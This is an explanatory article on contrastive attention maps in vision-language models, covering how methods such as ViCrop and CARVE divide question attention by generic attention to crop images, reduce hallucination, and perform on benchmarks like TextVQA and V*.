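# Contrastive attention maps in vision-language models: cancelling generic attention to improve grounding and reduce hallucination

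## How vision-language models attend to images, and how they hallucinate

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read documents and charts, and describe scenes. The models also make mistakes about what is plainly visible, such as misreading a sign, naming the wrong bird, or reporting a bottle on a table that has none.

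A contrastive attention map is used to locate the part of an image that is relevant to a particular question. To make the map, one runs the model twice on the same image, once with the question and once with a generic instruction such as "Write a general description of the image." The attention weights (numbers inside the model, explained below) from the first run are then divided by those from the second. This should cancel the attention pattern common to all requests and leave the part specific to the question. Several methods published since early 2025 crop or mask the image according to this map and have the model answer again. Whether this helps depends on how attention over an image works and on the kind of mistake one wants to fix.

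### From image to answer

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It combines an image encoder called CLIP, a small two-layer neural network, and a language model called Vicuna. Suppose a user gives it a street photograph and asks what word is on the shop sign. The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The small network then converts each vector to one of the same length as the language model's word vectors, an idea from the original LLaVA paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The language model processes the resulting 576 vectors, called visual tokens, much as it processes words.

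Resizing can shrink a small object to less than the width of one patch. If the original photograph was 2,000 pixels wide and the sign 80 pixels across, the sign ends up about 13 pixels across.

The remaining steps are the same for most models of this kind. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) describes how the visual tokens go before the question tokens, a token that opens the answer goes at the end, and the language model then generates the answer one token at a time (a text token is a word or a piece of one). Each new token joins the input before the model computes the next. On benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 usually gets an extra instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, so the first generated token often determines the answer.

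In these language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot change them. When LLaVA-1.5 receives two different questions about the same photograph, the vectors at the 576 visual positions are identical in every layer. The question affects only what information later positions take from those vectors.

Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open family from Alibaba, differs mainly in its grid. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model keeps the image near its original size, rounding height and width to multiples of 28 pixels. It also cuts the image into 14-pixel patches, but then merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token. Larger images therefore give more tokens, and an image of 1,120 by 840 pixels gives 4,800 patches and 1,200 visual tokens.

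### Queries, keys, heads and layers

Attention is the operation by which one position in the input takes information from others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the form that nearly all language models use. Each position has a current vector, and three learned matrices turn it into three further vectors. The query represents what a position needs from elsewhere. The key represents what a position has to match against. The value is the information it passes on. For a position with query q, the weight on position j is

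α_j = softmax(q·k / √d)_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

Here k_j is the key of position j, q·k_j is the dot product (the two vectors multiplied entry by entry, then added up), d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over every text and image position the query can draw on. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. For random vectors whose entries have variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so without the division nearly all the weight would go to one position when d is large.

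The weights in this formula are positive and add up to 1, so if one token gains weight, the others lose the same amount in total. Because the formula uses an exponential, a fixed difference in scaled score produces a fixed ratio in weight. A token whose scaled score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

Each such computation, with its own set of matrices, is called a head. A layer runs many heads in parallel and combines their outputs, and each layer works on the output of the one before. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 as having 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for every token it generates. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL has 36 layers in the 3-billion-parameter version and 28 in the 7-billion one.

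### From weights to a heat map

To draw an attention map, researchers choose a layer and a token position, usually the position that produces the first word of the answer. They average the attention weights over the layer's heads and discard the weights on text. For LLaVA-1.5, this leaves 576 weights, which they arrange in a 24 by 24 grid, colour by size, and lay over the image as a heat map.

Here is the arithmetic on a toy case with made-up numbers. The image has four patches (sky, shop sign, road and blank wall), there is one text token, d is 4, and the question is "What word is on the sign?" Say the dot products are 2 for the sky, 4 for the sign, 0 for the road, 6 for the wall and 6 for the text token. Dividing by √4 gives 1, 2, 0, 3 and 3. The exponentials of these are 2.7, 7.4, 1.0, 20.1 and 20.1, which add up to 51.3. Dividing each by that total gives the weights, and the four visual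 ones make this map:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sky: 0.05 | Shop sign: 0.14 |
| Bottom | Road: 0.02 | Blank wall: 0.39 |

The text token receives the other 0.39. The sign is brighter than the sky or the road, as it should be, but the brightest patch shows a blank wall.

How a model attends to an image varies considerably by layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, roughly layers 6 to 11 give the image little weight and show no spatial pattern, and layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few small regions, mostly those that contain the evidence. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (Ge, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar narrowing with depth in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

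Bi and colleagues find a somewhat different pattern, in which attention to the image is high in the early layers, then dips and recovers. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measure attention. Liu, Chen and colleagues measure it per token, whereas Bi and colleagues add it up over the whole image. The image supplied 576 of about 650 input tokens in Bi and colleagues' data, so a small amount per token could still add up to a large total. Either way, attention maps from layers 8 and 20 of the same model are not interchangeable.

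### Three ways to get an image wrong

As shorthand, we say that a model "looks" at a region when its attention weight falls there. Wrong answers about images come in at least three kinds.

A model can attend to the wrong region. Ge and colleagues give an example using photographs crowded with colourful bottles, from a text-reading benchmark. The attention of Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed scattered over the scene even in deep layers, and the model answered wrongly. On a simple photograph with one obvious target, its attention narrowed to that target.

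A model can attend to the right region of an image and still misread it. When Zhang and colleagues had an older model, BLIP-2, read a sign that said "moma", it output "ama". For a question about the type of bird in another photograph, it output "white", but the correct answer was "egret". The researchers then repeated the question while cropping the photograph more and more tightly around the bird, and the probability of "egret" rose with each crop. So the error came from having too little detail to distinguish an egret from other white birds, not from misinterpreting the word "type".

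A model can also answer from what its training data makes likely rather than from the image. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses a picture of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model may well answer "parrot", because pirates in stories have parrots. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited images of familiar things, adding a fifth leg to a dog and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. The models mostly gave the usual numbers.

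A heat map can help separate the first kind from the other two. It is much less useful for telling misreading from expectation, since attention may be in the right place in both cases. Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which deep-layer attention was on the right part of the image, but the answer joined "logitech" to "nano receiver", a phrase that was not in the image. They suspect that the two often occur together in training text, but a blurry label might have played a part.

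Other checks work better. If enlarging the relevant part of the image corrects the answer, the error probably came from a lack of detail. If the model gives the same answer without the image, expectation alone is enough to produce it. Vankadaru and DuTell use the second check in their method. They count an image as conflicting with expectation only if the model prefers the expected answer without seeing the image. On such conflicts from a collection of deliberately odd images, LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured the answer the image supports 73% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 80% of the time. Both favoured the expected answer in the remaining cases. The two causes of error can also combine, as blurring the images made the models favour the expected answer more often.

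### Grounding, hallucination and faithfulness

Three terms for success and failure come up constantly, and they don't mean the same thing.

Grounding means basing an answer on the image region that contains the evidence for it. Object hallucination means reporting an object that is not in the image. In one example from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a model invented objects including a bottle, a beverage and a condiment. Invented objects tend to be plausible. For the four models that Li and colleagues analysed, roughly half of all invented objects were among the ten most common in the image collection behind much of the models' training data. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

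The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the prompt. The original LLaVA included an invented object in 33% of its captions when asked to "Generate a short caption of the image", and in 63% when asked to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt produced longer captions, which leave more room for error.

A faithful answer depends on the evidence in the input and not on prior expectation. It can still be wrong, like "Ama", which does seem to come from the letters on the sign. A correct answer that isn't faithful is more troubling. Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of early 2025, and all five scored 100% at identifying and counting features of the unaltered subjects, such as the three stripes of the Adidas logo. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers were the ones that common knowledge would suggest. The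 perfect score on the originals was therefore poor evidence that the models had counted anything. A wrong count is not an object hallucination in the strict sense, because the dog and its legs are really there.

### What the benchmarks ask

Seven benchmarks recur in this research. The question counts here are for the versions that Zhang and colleagues used.

- TextVQA asks questions whose answers are words or numbers visible in a photograph, such as a brand name on a can. It has 5,000 questions.
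- V* (pronounced "V star") asks about small details in very large images, which average about 2,250 by 1,580 pixels. It has only 191 questions, so a single answer moves the score by half a percentage point.
- POPE asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of them concern objects that are present. The absent objects come from a random draw, from the most common objects, or from those that usually accompany what is in the picture. It is the only one of the seven that targets object hallucination directly, though a yes or no about presence cannot reveal a wrong count or a misread word.
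- A-OKVQA asks about photographs in a way that also requires general knowledge of the world. It has 1,145 questions.
- DocVQA asks for information from images of documents, with 5,349 questions.
- ChartQA asks questions about charts.
- ScienceQA asks multiple-choice science questions, some of which come with an image, and tests knowledge and reasoning more than eyesight.

An improvement on TextVQA or V* mostly means the model read or found something small, while one on ScienceQA could have little to do with the image.

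### Why a raw attention map misleads

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) plotted the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B for individual words and found bright spots in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of the spots were in the background, like the blank wall in the toy example. The tokens at these spots are attention sinks, meaning they draw much attention although they carry little relevant content. Blocking the model's access to them barely changed its performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens seriously damaged it. A large attention weight therefore doesn't prove that the answer depends on that patch.

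This is a practical problem for anyone cropping an image by its attention map. If the question in the four-patch example changes to "What colour is the road?", the road's scaled score might rise from 0 to 2 and the sign's fall from 2 to 0, while the scores of the sky, the wall and the text token stay the same. The road would then get a weight of 0.14 and the sign 0.02, but the wall would still get 0.39, so a crop around the brightest patch would show the wall for both questions. The two maps together are more informative than either one alone, because the sign's weight differs between them by a factor of about seven while the wall's weight is the same.

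## Computing a contrastive attention map

The simplest way to compare two attention maps is to divide one by the other, patch by patch. Zhang and colleagues did this in ViCrop, a cropping method from February 2025, and called the result relative attention. CARVE, which Ge and colleagues published that September, adds a constant to the denominator and builds the new image differently. Both methods need access to the model's attention weights, so they work on open models but not through a service that returns only text.

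### Relative attention and ViCrop

For LLaVA-1.5 the computation is short. Give the model the image and the task prompt (the specific question), and make a head-averaged attention map for the token that opens the answer. Then make a second map from the same layer with the same image and a generic prompt, which for Zhang and colleagues is "Write a general description of the image." For each visual token i, relative attention is

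R_i = A_i(Q) / A_i(G)

where A(Q) is the map under the task prompt and A(G), the generic attention, is the map under the generic prompt. A score of 3 means the question drew three times as much attention to that patch as the request for a description did. An attention sink that is equally bright under both prompts scores 1, however bright it is.

Some models need an extra step. BLIP-2, for example, condenses all its image patches into 32 tokens before passing them to the language model, so a weight on one token doesn't correspond to a single patch. But the network that condenses the patches has its own attention weights from each token to each patch. Zhang and colleagues multiply the answer's weight on each token by that token's weight on a patch, then add the products over all tokens. Doing this for every patch gives a map over patches, and the division then works as before.

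ViCrop uses the map from a single layer, chosen using a small set of TextVQA questions. In LLaVA-1.5, this is layer 14. Averaging over all layers gave about the same accuracy.

To turn the map into a crop, the software slides windows of six sizes over the image, from 1 to 2 times the model's input size (336 to 672 pixels on a side for LLaVA-1.5). For each size, it finds the position where the relative attention inside the window has the largest sum. Because bigger windows nearly always have larger sums, it then compares each window's sum with the average sum at the neighbouring positions and picks the window with the biggest gap. The gap is small for a window that is much too large or too small for the object, because its sum drops little when it moves one step.

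The software resizes the chosen crop to the model's input size and adds it to the prompt alongside the original image. LLaVA-1.5 then answers from 1,152 visual tokens instead of 576. The shop sign from the previous section, which shrank to less than one patch, keeps its original 80 pixels in a 336-pixel crop and spans nearly six patches.

The images in V* are so large that the model might miss the object when given the whole image. ViCrop therefore cuts each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computes a map for each block, and joins the maps before choosing where to crop.

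### Earlier methods

Before the ratio, the same four researchers had built att-CROP, a method that crops images by attention for BLIP-2. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) describes how it plays down irrelevant patches without a generic prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much more probable the model's answer would become with slightly more attention there. Negative gradients count as zero. An edge filter then removes flat areas such as blue sky. Of the 256 patches, att-CROP keeps the 30 with the highest scores, groups those that touch, and draws the smallest rectangle around the group with the highest total.

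Comparing attention between tasks also has a precedent in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022). The paper used CLIP, whose image encoder never receives the text, so a written question can't redirect its attention. Menon and colleagues instead trained small additions to the image input, one for reading text and one for recognising objects, and computed an attention map with each. Their test photographs showed objects with sticky notes bearing unrelated words. Subtracting the object map from the text map left mostly the notes, and the reverse subtraction left more of the objects. They used these differences only as illustrations, and they compared two specific tasks, whereas relative attention compares a specific task with a generic one.

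### Adding a constant

Plain division has a weakness. If a patch has a weight of 0.001 under the generic prompt and 0.004 under the question, its relative attention is 4, even though the model hardly attends to it in either case. CARVE guards against this by adding a constant λ (lambda) to the denominator:

Â_i = A_i(Q) / (A_i(G) + λ)

Ge and colleagues set λ to 0.05, which cuts the score of that patch from 4 to about 0.08.

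Here is a full example, again with made-up numbers. The photograph has four regions, and the question is about the shop sign. The weights in each map add up to 1 because the maps leave out the text tokens.

| Region | Generic attention | Question attention | Ratio without λ | Ratio with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blank wall | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2. Sky | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
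| 3. Road | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4. Shop sign | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A crop around the brightest region of the raw question map would show the wall. The sign scores highest with both ratios because it is the only region that gained attention when the question replaced the generic prompt. The constant lowers every score, but it has the largest effect on regions with little generic attention, so the sign loses a third of its score and the wall loses about a tenth.

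### CARVE step by step

CARVE runs the model three times. With the settings that Ge and colleagues used for their extended tests, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Question pass.** The model answers the question about the full image. The software saves an attention map for each of layers 20 to 25 and each of the first five generated tokens, which makes 30 maps.
2. **Generic pass.** The model responds to "Write a general description of the image." The software saves the same 30 maps.
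3. **Contrast.** The software divides each question map by the generic map from the same layer and token position, with λ added to the denominator.
4. **Fusion.** It lays each of the 30 ratio maps out over the image and adds them up. All layers count equally, but the five tokens have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the fifth token supplies a third of the total weight. The reason for favouring later tokens is that they can draw on more of the text before them.
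5. **Threshold.** It keeps the top 30% of pixels by score. Ge and colleagues call this proportion p.
6. **Regions.** It groups kept pixels that touch into connected regions, adds up the scores in each, and keeps the K regions with the highest totals. Here K is 1.
7. **New image.** It masks everything outside the chosen region, crops the image to that region, and enlarges the result.
8. **Answer pass.** The model answers the original question from the new image alone.

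Several of these choices are not fully settled. Layers 20 to 25 sit at different relative depths in different models. Layer 25 is near the end of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only about two-thirds of the way through the 36-layer 3B version. Ge and colleagues still found that this range worked best, of those they tried, on all four of their models. Keeping two or three regions worked best on a sample of 1,000 TextVQA questions, so the standard setting of K = 1 is probably not the best.

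The contrast step also pairs tokens only by position. If the answer is a brand name and the description begins "The image shows", CARVE divides the map for the second piece of the brand name by the map for "image". It's hard to see why those two tokens should share a background pattern more than any other two. Using only the final token, instead of a weighted sum over all of them, gave equal or slightly better accuracy in nearly every test. Anyone implementing the fused version has to decide how to handle answers shorter than five tokens, which are common in TextVQA. Summing over the tokens that exist seems the natural choice.

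Ge and colleagues tested five versions of the generic prompt with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 TextVQA questions. All five improved on the plain model's 72.4% accuracy. "Write a general description of the image." reached 77.2%, and the others scored between 74.8% and 75.8%. They also preferred it to "Describe this image in detail." because it led the model to write less. The wording therefore matters somewhat, but they chose it largely for its effect on answer accuracy, which doesn't show that it captures the generic pattern best.

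### Where the ratio comes from

Ge and colleagues derive the formula from an assumption about attention. They suppose that the question map is the product of two lists of numbers, multiplied entry by entry (a Hadamard product):

A(Q) = F_vis ⊗ F_sem

F_vis depends only on the image, while F_sem also depends on the question. Under a generic prompt, every entry of F_sem is assumed to be about 1, so A(G) is approximately equal to F_vis. The next step is to recover F_sem from the two maps. The factorization itself is also an assumption, and real attention may not factor this way.

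Write a_i for the score to be found at visual token i, q_i for its question attention and g_i for its generic attention. The best scores are those that minimise

J = Σ_i (a_i g_i − q_i)² + λ Σ_i a_i² g_i

The first sum measures how badly the scores, multiplied by generic attention, reproduce the question map. The second sum penalises large scores, and penalises them more where generic attention is high. No term in J involves two different tokens, so each score can be found separately. Dropping the subscripts, the part of J for one token is

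(a g − q)² + λ a² g

Its derivative with respect to a must be zero at the minimum:

2g(a g − q) + 2λ a g = 0

Since g is positive, both sides can be divided by 2g:

a g − q + λ a = 0

Collecting the terms in a gives

a (g + λ) = q

and therefore

a = q / (g + λ)

The second derivative is 2g(g + λ), which is always positive, so this is the only minimum. When λ is zero, the minimum is at q / g, which is relative attention.

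The shop sign shows the trade-off. It has g = 0.10 and q = 0.30, so a score of 3 reproduces its question attention exactly. This makes the first term 0, but the penalty is 0.05 × 9 × 0.10 = 0.045. A score of 2 raises the first term to 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.02, so the total falls to 0.03.

The derivation is correct, but it supports the ratio less than it may appear to, because the result depends on the factor g in the penalty. A more standard penalty, λ Σ a_i², omits that factor, and the same steps then give a = q g / (g² + λ). In the four-region example, this formula gives 0.75 for the wall and 0.50 for the sign, so the crop would show the wall again. The assumption about F_vis and F_sem doesn't determine which penalty to use. The main argument for CARVE's penalty is that it yields a sensible ratio, so the ratio has to be justified by how well it works in practice.

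### How large λ should be

Whether a given λ is large or small depends on the size of the attention weights. In the four-region example, the weights run from 0.10 to 0.50, so a λ of 0.05 is a modest correction. But LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens whose weights add up to less than 1, so the average weight is below 0.002. A λ of 0.05 is then almost 30 times the typical weight it is added to.

Suppose each of the four regions consists of 100 visual tokens that share its weight equally. Each wall token then has a generic weight of 0.005 and a question weight of 0.0045, and each sign token has 0.001 and 0.003. With λ still at 0.05, the wall tokens score 0.082 and the sign tokens 0.059, so the wall ranks first, as it did in the raw map.

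The denominator is nearly the same everywhere except at very strong sinks, so the division hardly changes the ranking. A generic weight of 0.05 halves a token's score, while an average weight lowers it by about 3%. Ge and colleagues' derivation that the ratio recovers F_sem applies only to tokens whose generic attention is much larger than λ, and with hundreds of tokens, few can meet that condition.

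None of the eight steps above rescales the maps before the division, so anyone who applies the formula to raw attention weights should check that the contrast has an effect. In this example, dividing λ by 100 restores the scores in the table, and the sign again scores highest. Rescaling each map to an average weight of 1 would also make λ mean the same thing for images with different numbers of tokens. Relative attention doesn't need this rescaling because it has no constant and the scale cancels out, but very small denominators can still be a problem.

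### PromptCD's visual half

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, present the same computation as part of a broader method for steering models with pairs of prompts. They call the question the positive prompt and the generic instruction the negative prompt. Their formula for images is

Â_i = A_i(P) / (A_i(N) + λ)

which is CARVE's formula with P in place of Q and N in place of G. The assumption behind it is also the same product of two parts. So are the later steps: threshold, connected regions, mask, crop and enlargement. The one difference in the description is that PromptCD gives deeper layers more weight when it adds up the maps, whereas CARVE gives more weight to later tokens.

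The name PromptCD, short for Polarity-Prompt Contrastive Decoding, can be misleading here because it describes the method's other half, which is for text-only models. Contrastive decoding means choosing each output word by comparing two word distributions. The text-only half scores a candidate word by the logarithm of its probability under the positive prompt, minus γ times the logarithm of its probability under the negative prompt, where γ sets the strength of the contrast. It excludes words that are implausible under the positive prompt. The negative prompt in this half can request the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to answer from its own knowledge instead of the supplied text.

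The visual half changes only the image, and the model then generates text in the usual way. If the image shows an eagle on a pirate's shoulder, the model may still give the word "parrot" a high probability. The visual half can give the model a closer view of the eagle, but it doesn't directly lower that probability.

PromptCD's visual results are not independent evidence for CARVE's. The two papers share several authors and many accuracy figures, and both report 1.34 seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA.

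### Adding a crop or replacing the image

ViCrop and CARVE differ most in the final input to the model. ViCrop supplies the original image along with the crop, so the whole scene is still available if the crop is badly placed. CARVE supplies only the new image, so the model loses the evidence if the map highlights the wrong region.

Even a correct region can leave out information needed to answer the question. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the model had to say which of two marked points was closer to the camera. CARVE kept the areas around both points but removed the ground between them, which showed their relative depth, and the model answered wrongly. Raising p keeps more of the image, and at p = 1 the model receives the original.

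ViCrop keeps everything inside the cropped window, while CARVE also masks the pixels in the crop that don't belong to the chosen region. This masking removes nearby distractions but may also remove part of the object.

### Computing cost

Three passes take about three times as long as one. Ge and colleagues measured GPU time per question and peak memory on 100 ChartQA questions:

| Model | Plain model | CARVE | Increase | Extra memory |
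|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 358 ms | 1,038 ms | 2.9 times | 0.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 415 ms | 1,286 ms | 3.1 times | 0.7 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 149 ms | 506 ms | 3.4 times | 1.6 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 233 ms | 762 ms | 3.3 times | 3.2 GB |

The extra memory goes mainly to storing attention maps during the first two passes. Ge and colleagues also list times on TextVQA of 0.17 seconds for the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.34 seconds for CARVE. These times can't be compared to get CARVE's slowdown, because the 0.17 matches a figure that Zhang and colleagues report as the time per answer token. Zhang and colleagues put the overhead of relative attention in ViCrop at 1.16 seconds on the same model. This overhead doesn't grow with answer length, because ViCrop needs attention from only one token.

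The easiest way to reduce computation is to reuse the generic maps. They depend on the image and the fixed generic prompt, not on the question, so one generic pass can serve every question about an image. POPE has about 9,000 questions on 500 images, so reuse cuts the generic passes from about 9,000 to 500 and the total number of passes by almost a third.

Ge and colleagues also propose stopping the first two passes after layer 25, since the method uses no maps from deeper layers. They estimate that this saves about 7% of the computation in a 28-layer model, or about 37% when combined with reuse for many questions per image. However, the model must run all 28 layers to produce one token before it can start the next, so early stopping suits a version that uses only the first token's maps. With five tokens, only the last can stop early.

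Software can also save computation by processing the image once, storing the results, and running both the question prompt and the generic prompt from there. This works because the visual tokens come before the text, so their vectors are the same in both passes. Only the answer pass has to start from the beginning, because it has a new image.

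## The view that clutter scatters attention and contrast restores it

Ge and colleagues designed CARVE on the theory that visual clutter distracts vision-language models, much as it distracts a person looking for one product on a crowded shelf. On this account, a busy image scatters the model's attention, which leads to wrong answers. The model's attention when given a question contains a useful signal, but a pattern that comes from the image alone obscures it. Cancelling that pattern and removing the clutter should therefore correct many errors without any training.

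Bi and colleagues, who developed PromptCD, make a similar argument from experiments on text. In one example, they told a Llama 2 model, falsely, that the official language of France is English, then asked it to name the official language of a Frenchman's home country. The prompt raised the model's score for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" still scored higher, at 17.6. Bi and colleagues concluded that the desired response is often present inside the model but too weak to be chosen, and that contrasting two prompts can amplify it. For images, they treat attention to the relevant region as the weak signal.

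The argument about images has two steps, from clutter to scattered attention and from scattered attention to errors. Ge and colleagues measured both.

### Measuring clutter and scatter

They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and questions from TextVQA, and measured clutter in two ways. Texture complexity is the share of an image's pixels that a standard edge-detection program marks as edges. A blank wall scores near 0, and a shelf of labelled bottles scores much higher. For colour complexity, they sorted the pixels into 180 hues and computed

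C = −(1 / ln 180) Σ_b ρ_b ln ρ_b

where ρ_b is the share of pixels with hue b. An image with a single hue scores 0, and one with equal amounts of all 180 scores 1.

Attention entropy, their measure of scatter, has nearly the same formula:

H = −Σ_i a_i ln a_i

Here a_i is the attention weight on visual token i. With four patches, attention that falls entirely on one patch has an entropy of 0, and attention spread equally over all four has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Ge and colleagues computed the entropy at the last generated token and averaged it over layers.

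Ge and colleagues divided each complexity scale into ten intervals and averaged the entropy within each one. The average entropy rose almost linearly with both kinds of complexity. Averaging hides the variation between images, though, so clutter might still be a poor predictor of entropy for any single image.

Accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as attention entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8. An entropy of 5.1 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 160 tokens, and 6.8 to about 900. In deeper layers, entropy was lower and the differences between images were larger.

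Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens. In CARVE's accuracy tests, Qwen2.5-VL receives images of 448 by 448 pixels, which give 256 visual tokens and a maximum entropy of about 5.5. The entropy study reports values up to 6.8, which suggests that it used larger images or a different base for the logarithm. If the images kept their original sizes, the larger ones had more tokens and could reach a higher entropy regardless of their content.

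### From correlation to cause

Even without that complication, the study shows only a correlation. Cluttered photographs tend to contain more words that a model could mistake for the answer, and the relevant text is often smaller. Either could make a question harder and spread the attention out, without the spread causing the error. Causation could also run the other way, since a model that can't identify the answer may keep attending to several candidates. The study also measures entropy at the last generated token, after the model has produced any earlier words of its answer.

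Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes. If 90% of it falls on a patch of blank wall, the entropy is low but the map is useless. This seems to be a common problem. In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about objects in everyday photographs and averaged its attention into one map per question. The brightest token was the top-left corner token 89% of the time. It was on the relevant object only 9.7% of the time, about half the rate for a token chosen at random. In all six models they tested, at least 90% of the misses fell on attention sinks. These maps failed because of strong attention to a few irrelevant tokens, not because clutter scattered the attention. The finding supports the idea that there is a generic pattern worth cancelling, but it casts doubt on clutter as its main source.

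Ge and colleagues also changed some images by hand, which is better evidence about causes. They took two cluttered TextVQA photographs that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had misread, gradually masked the background, then cropped each image to the relevant part and enlarged it to the original size. The correct word eventually became more probable than the wrong one in both photographs, with about 2% of the image masked in one and about 65% in the other.

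The question and the model stayed the same, so the change in the image must have caused the change in the answer. But the procedure both removes distractions and enlarges the text, and either could help. Enlargement could explain a great deal of the change in the 65% case, but it can't explain much of it in the 2% case, because removing so little leaves almost no room to enlarge the rest. There are also only two examples, and the person who did the masking knew where the answer was. A cleaner experiment would add clutter around a sign while keeping the sign the same size.

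CARVE does the masking automatically, and Ge and colleagues illustrate it with similar cases. In one, the model failed to read a Bridgestone sign in a street scene until CARVE removed the surrounding buildings and vehicles. In another, which showed several decorated mugs, the model gave the correct answer, "star", once CARVE had removed all but the relevant mug.

### CARVE's accuracy

The main tests cover two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. All four models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. Input images were fixed at 448 by 448 pixels for Qwen and 336 by 336 for LLaVA. For TextVQA, the models received only the image and the question, without the machine-read text that some evaluations add to the prompt.

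The table gives accuracy in percent for the plain model and for CARVE, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. The CARVE results use attention from the final generated token, which was usually the best of the settings tested.

| Model | A-OKVQA | V* | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.0 → 79.2 (+6.2) | 50.3 → 57.1 (+6.8) | 72.8 → 76.4 (+3.6) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0 → 78.3 (+3.3) | 50.8 → 59.7 (+8.9) | 75.0 → 81.9 (+6.9) |
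| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.5 → 78.2 (+6.7) | 38.7 → 66.5 (+27.8) | 47.8 → 58.2 (+10.4) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.7 → 76.9 (+1.2) | 42.4 → 74.3 (+31.9) | 57.1 → 61.2 (+4.1) |

Ge and colleagues usually report relative gains, which look larger than gains in percentage points, especially when the starting accuracy is low. Their headline figure of "up to 75% improvement" is LLaVA-1.5-13B's rise from 42.4% to 74.3% on V*, or 31.9 points. V* is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 36.0%, according to Fu and colleagues, so the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B did little better than guessing.

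Accuracy rose for every model on all three benchmarks and on POPE, which tests for invented objects. The gains were largest on V* for each model, which fits the theory, since every V* question concerns a small target in a cluttered scene. However, these gains reflect the whole method. Masking the image with the raw question map, without dividing by generic attention, also improved accuracy, though by less.

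Because V* has only 191 questions, Ge and colleagues checked how much of the gain could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples of 191 questions, with repeats allowed, and computed the range that contained 95% of the resulting accuracies. They also counted the questions on which CARVE changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse.

| Model | Plain model, 95% range | CARVE, 95% range | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
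|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.9–57.6 | 49.7–64.4 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.5–58.1 | 52.4–66.0 | 30 | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.9–46.1 | 59.7–72.8 | 71 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.6–49.7 | 67.5–80.1 | 75 | 14 |

The ranges overlap for the Qwen models, but the last two columns are a better guide because they compare the methods on the same questions. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if changes in either direction were equally likely. That probability was below 5% for both Qwen models and below 0.1% for both LLaVA models, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the four gains. CARVE also introduces some errors. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 74 questions correctly from the full image, but it got 18 of those wrong with CARVE.

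The test accounts only for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, not for choices such as prompt wording or input size, and input size matters a lot here. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.7% on TextVQA for Qwen2.5-VL with no added method, higher than the 81.9% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached with CARVE at 448 by 448 pixels. The two evaluations may differ in other respects, but some of CARVE's gain on Qwen probably comes from recovering accuracy lost to the small input size.

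### Which layers and tokens work best

Ge and colleagues found that maps from deeper layers gave better crops, as expected if attention becomes more focused with depth. On TextVQA, the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B model scored 47.8%. CARVE raised this to 49.2% with maps from layers 10 to 15, 56.4% with layers 15 to 20, and 57.9% with layers 20 to 25. The plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B model scored 75.0%, and CARVE scored 75.0%, 79.5% and 81.7% with the same three ranges.

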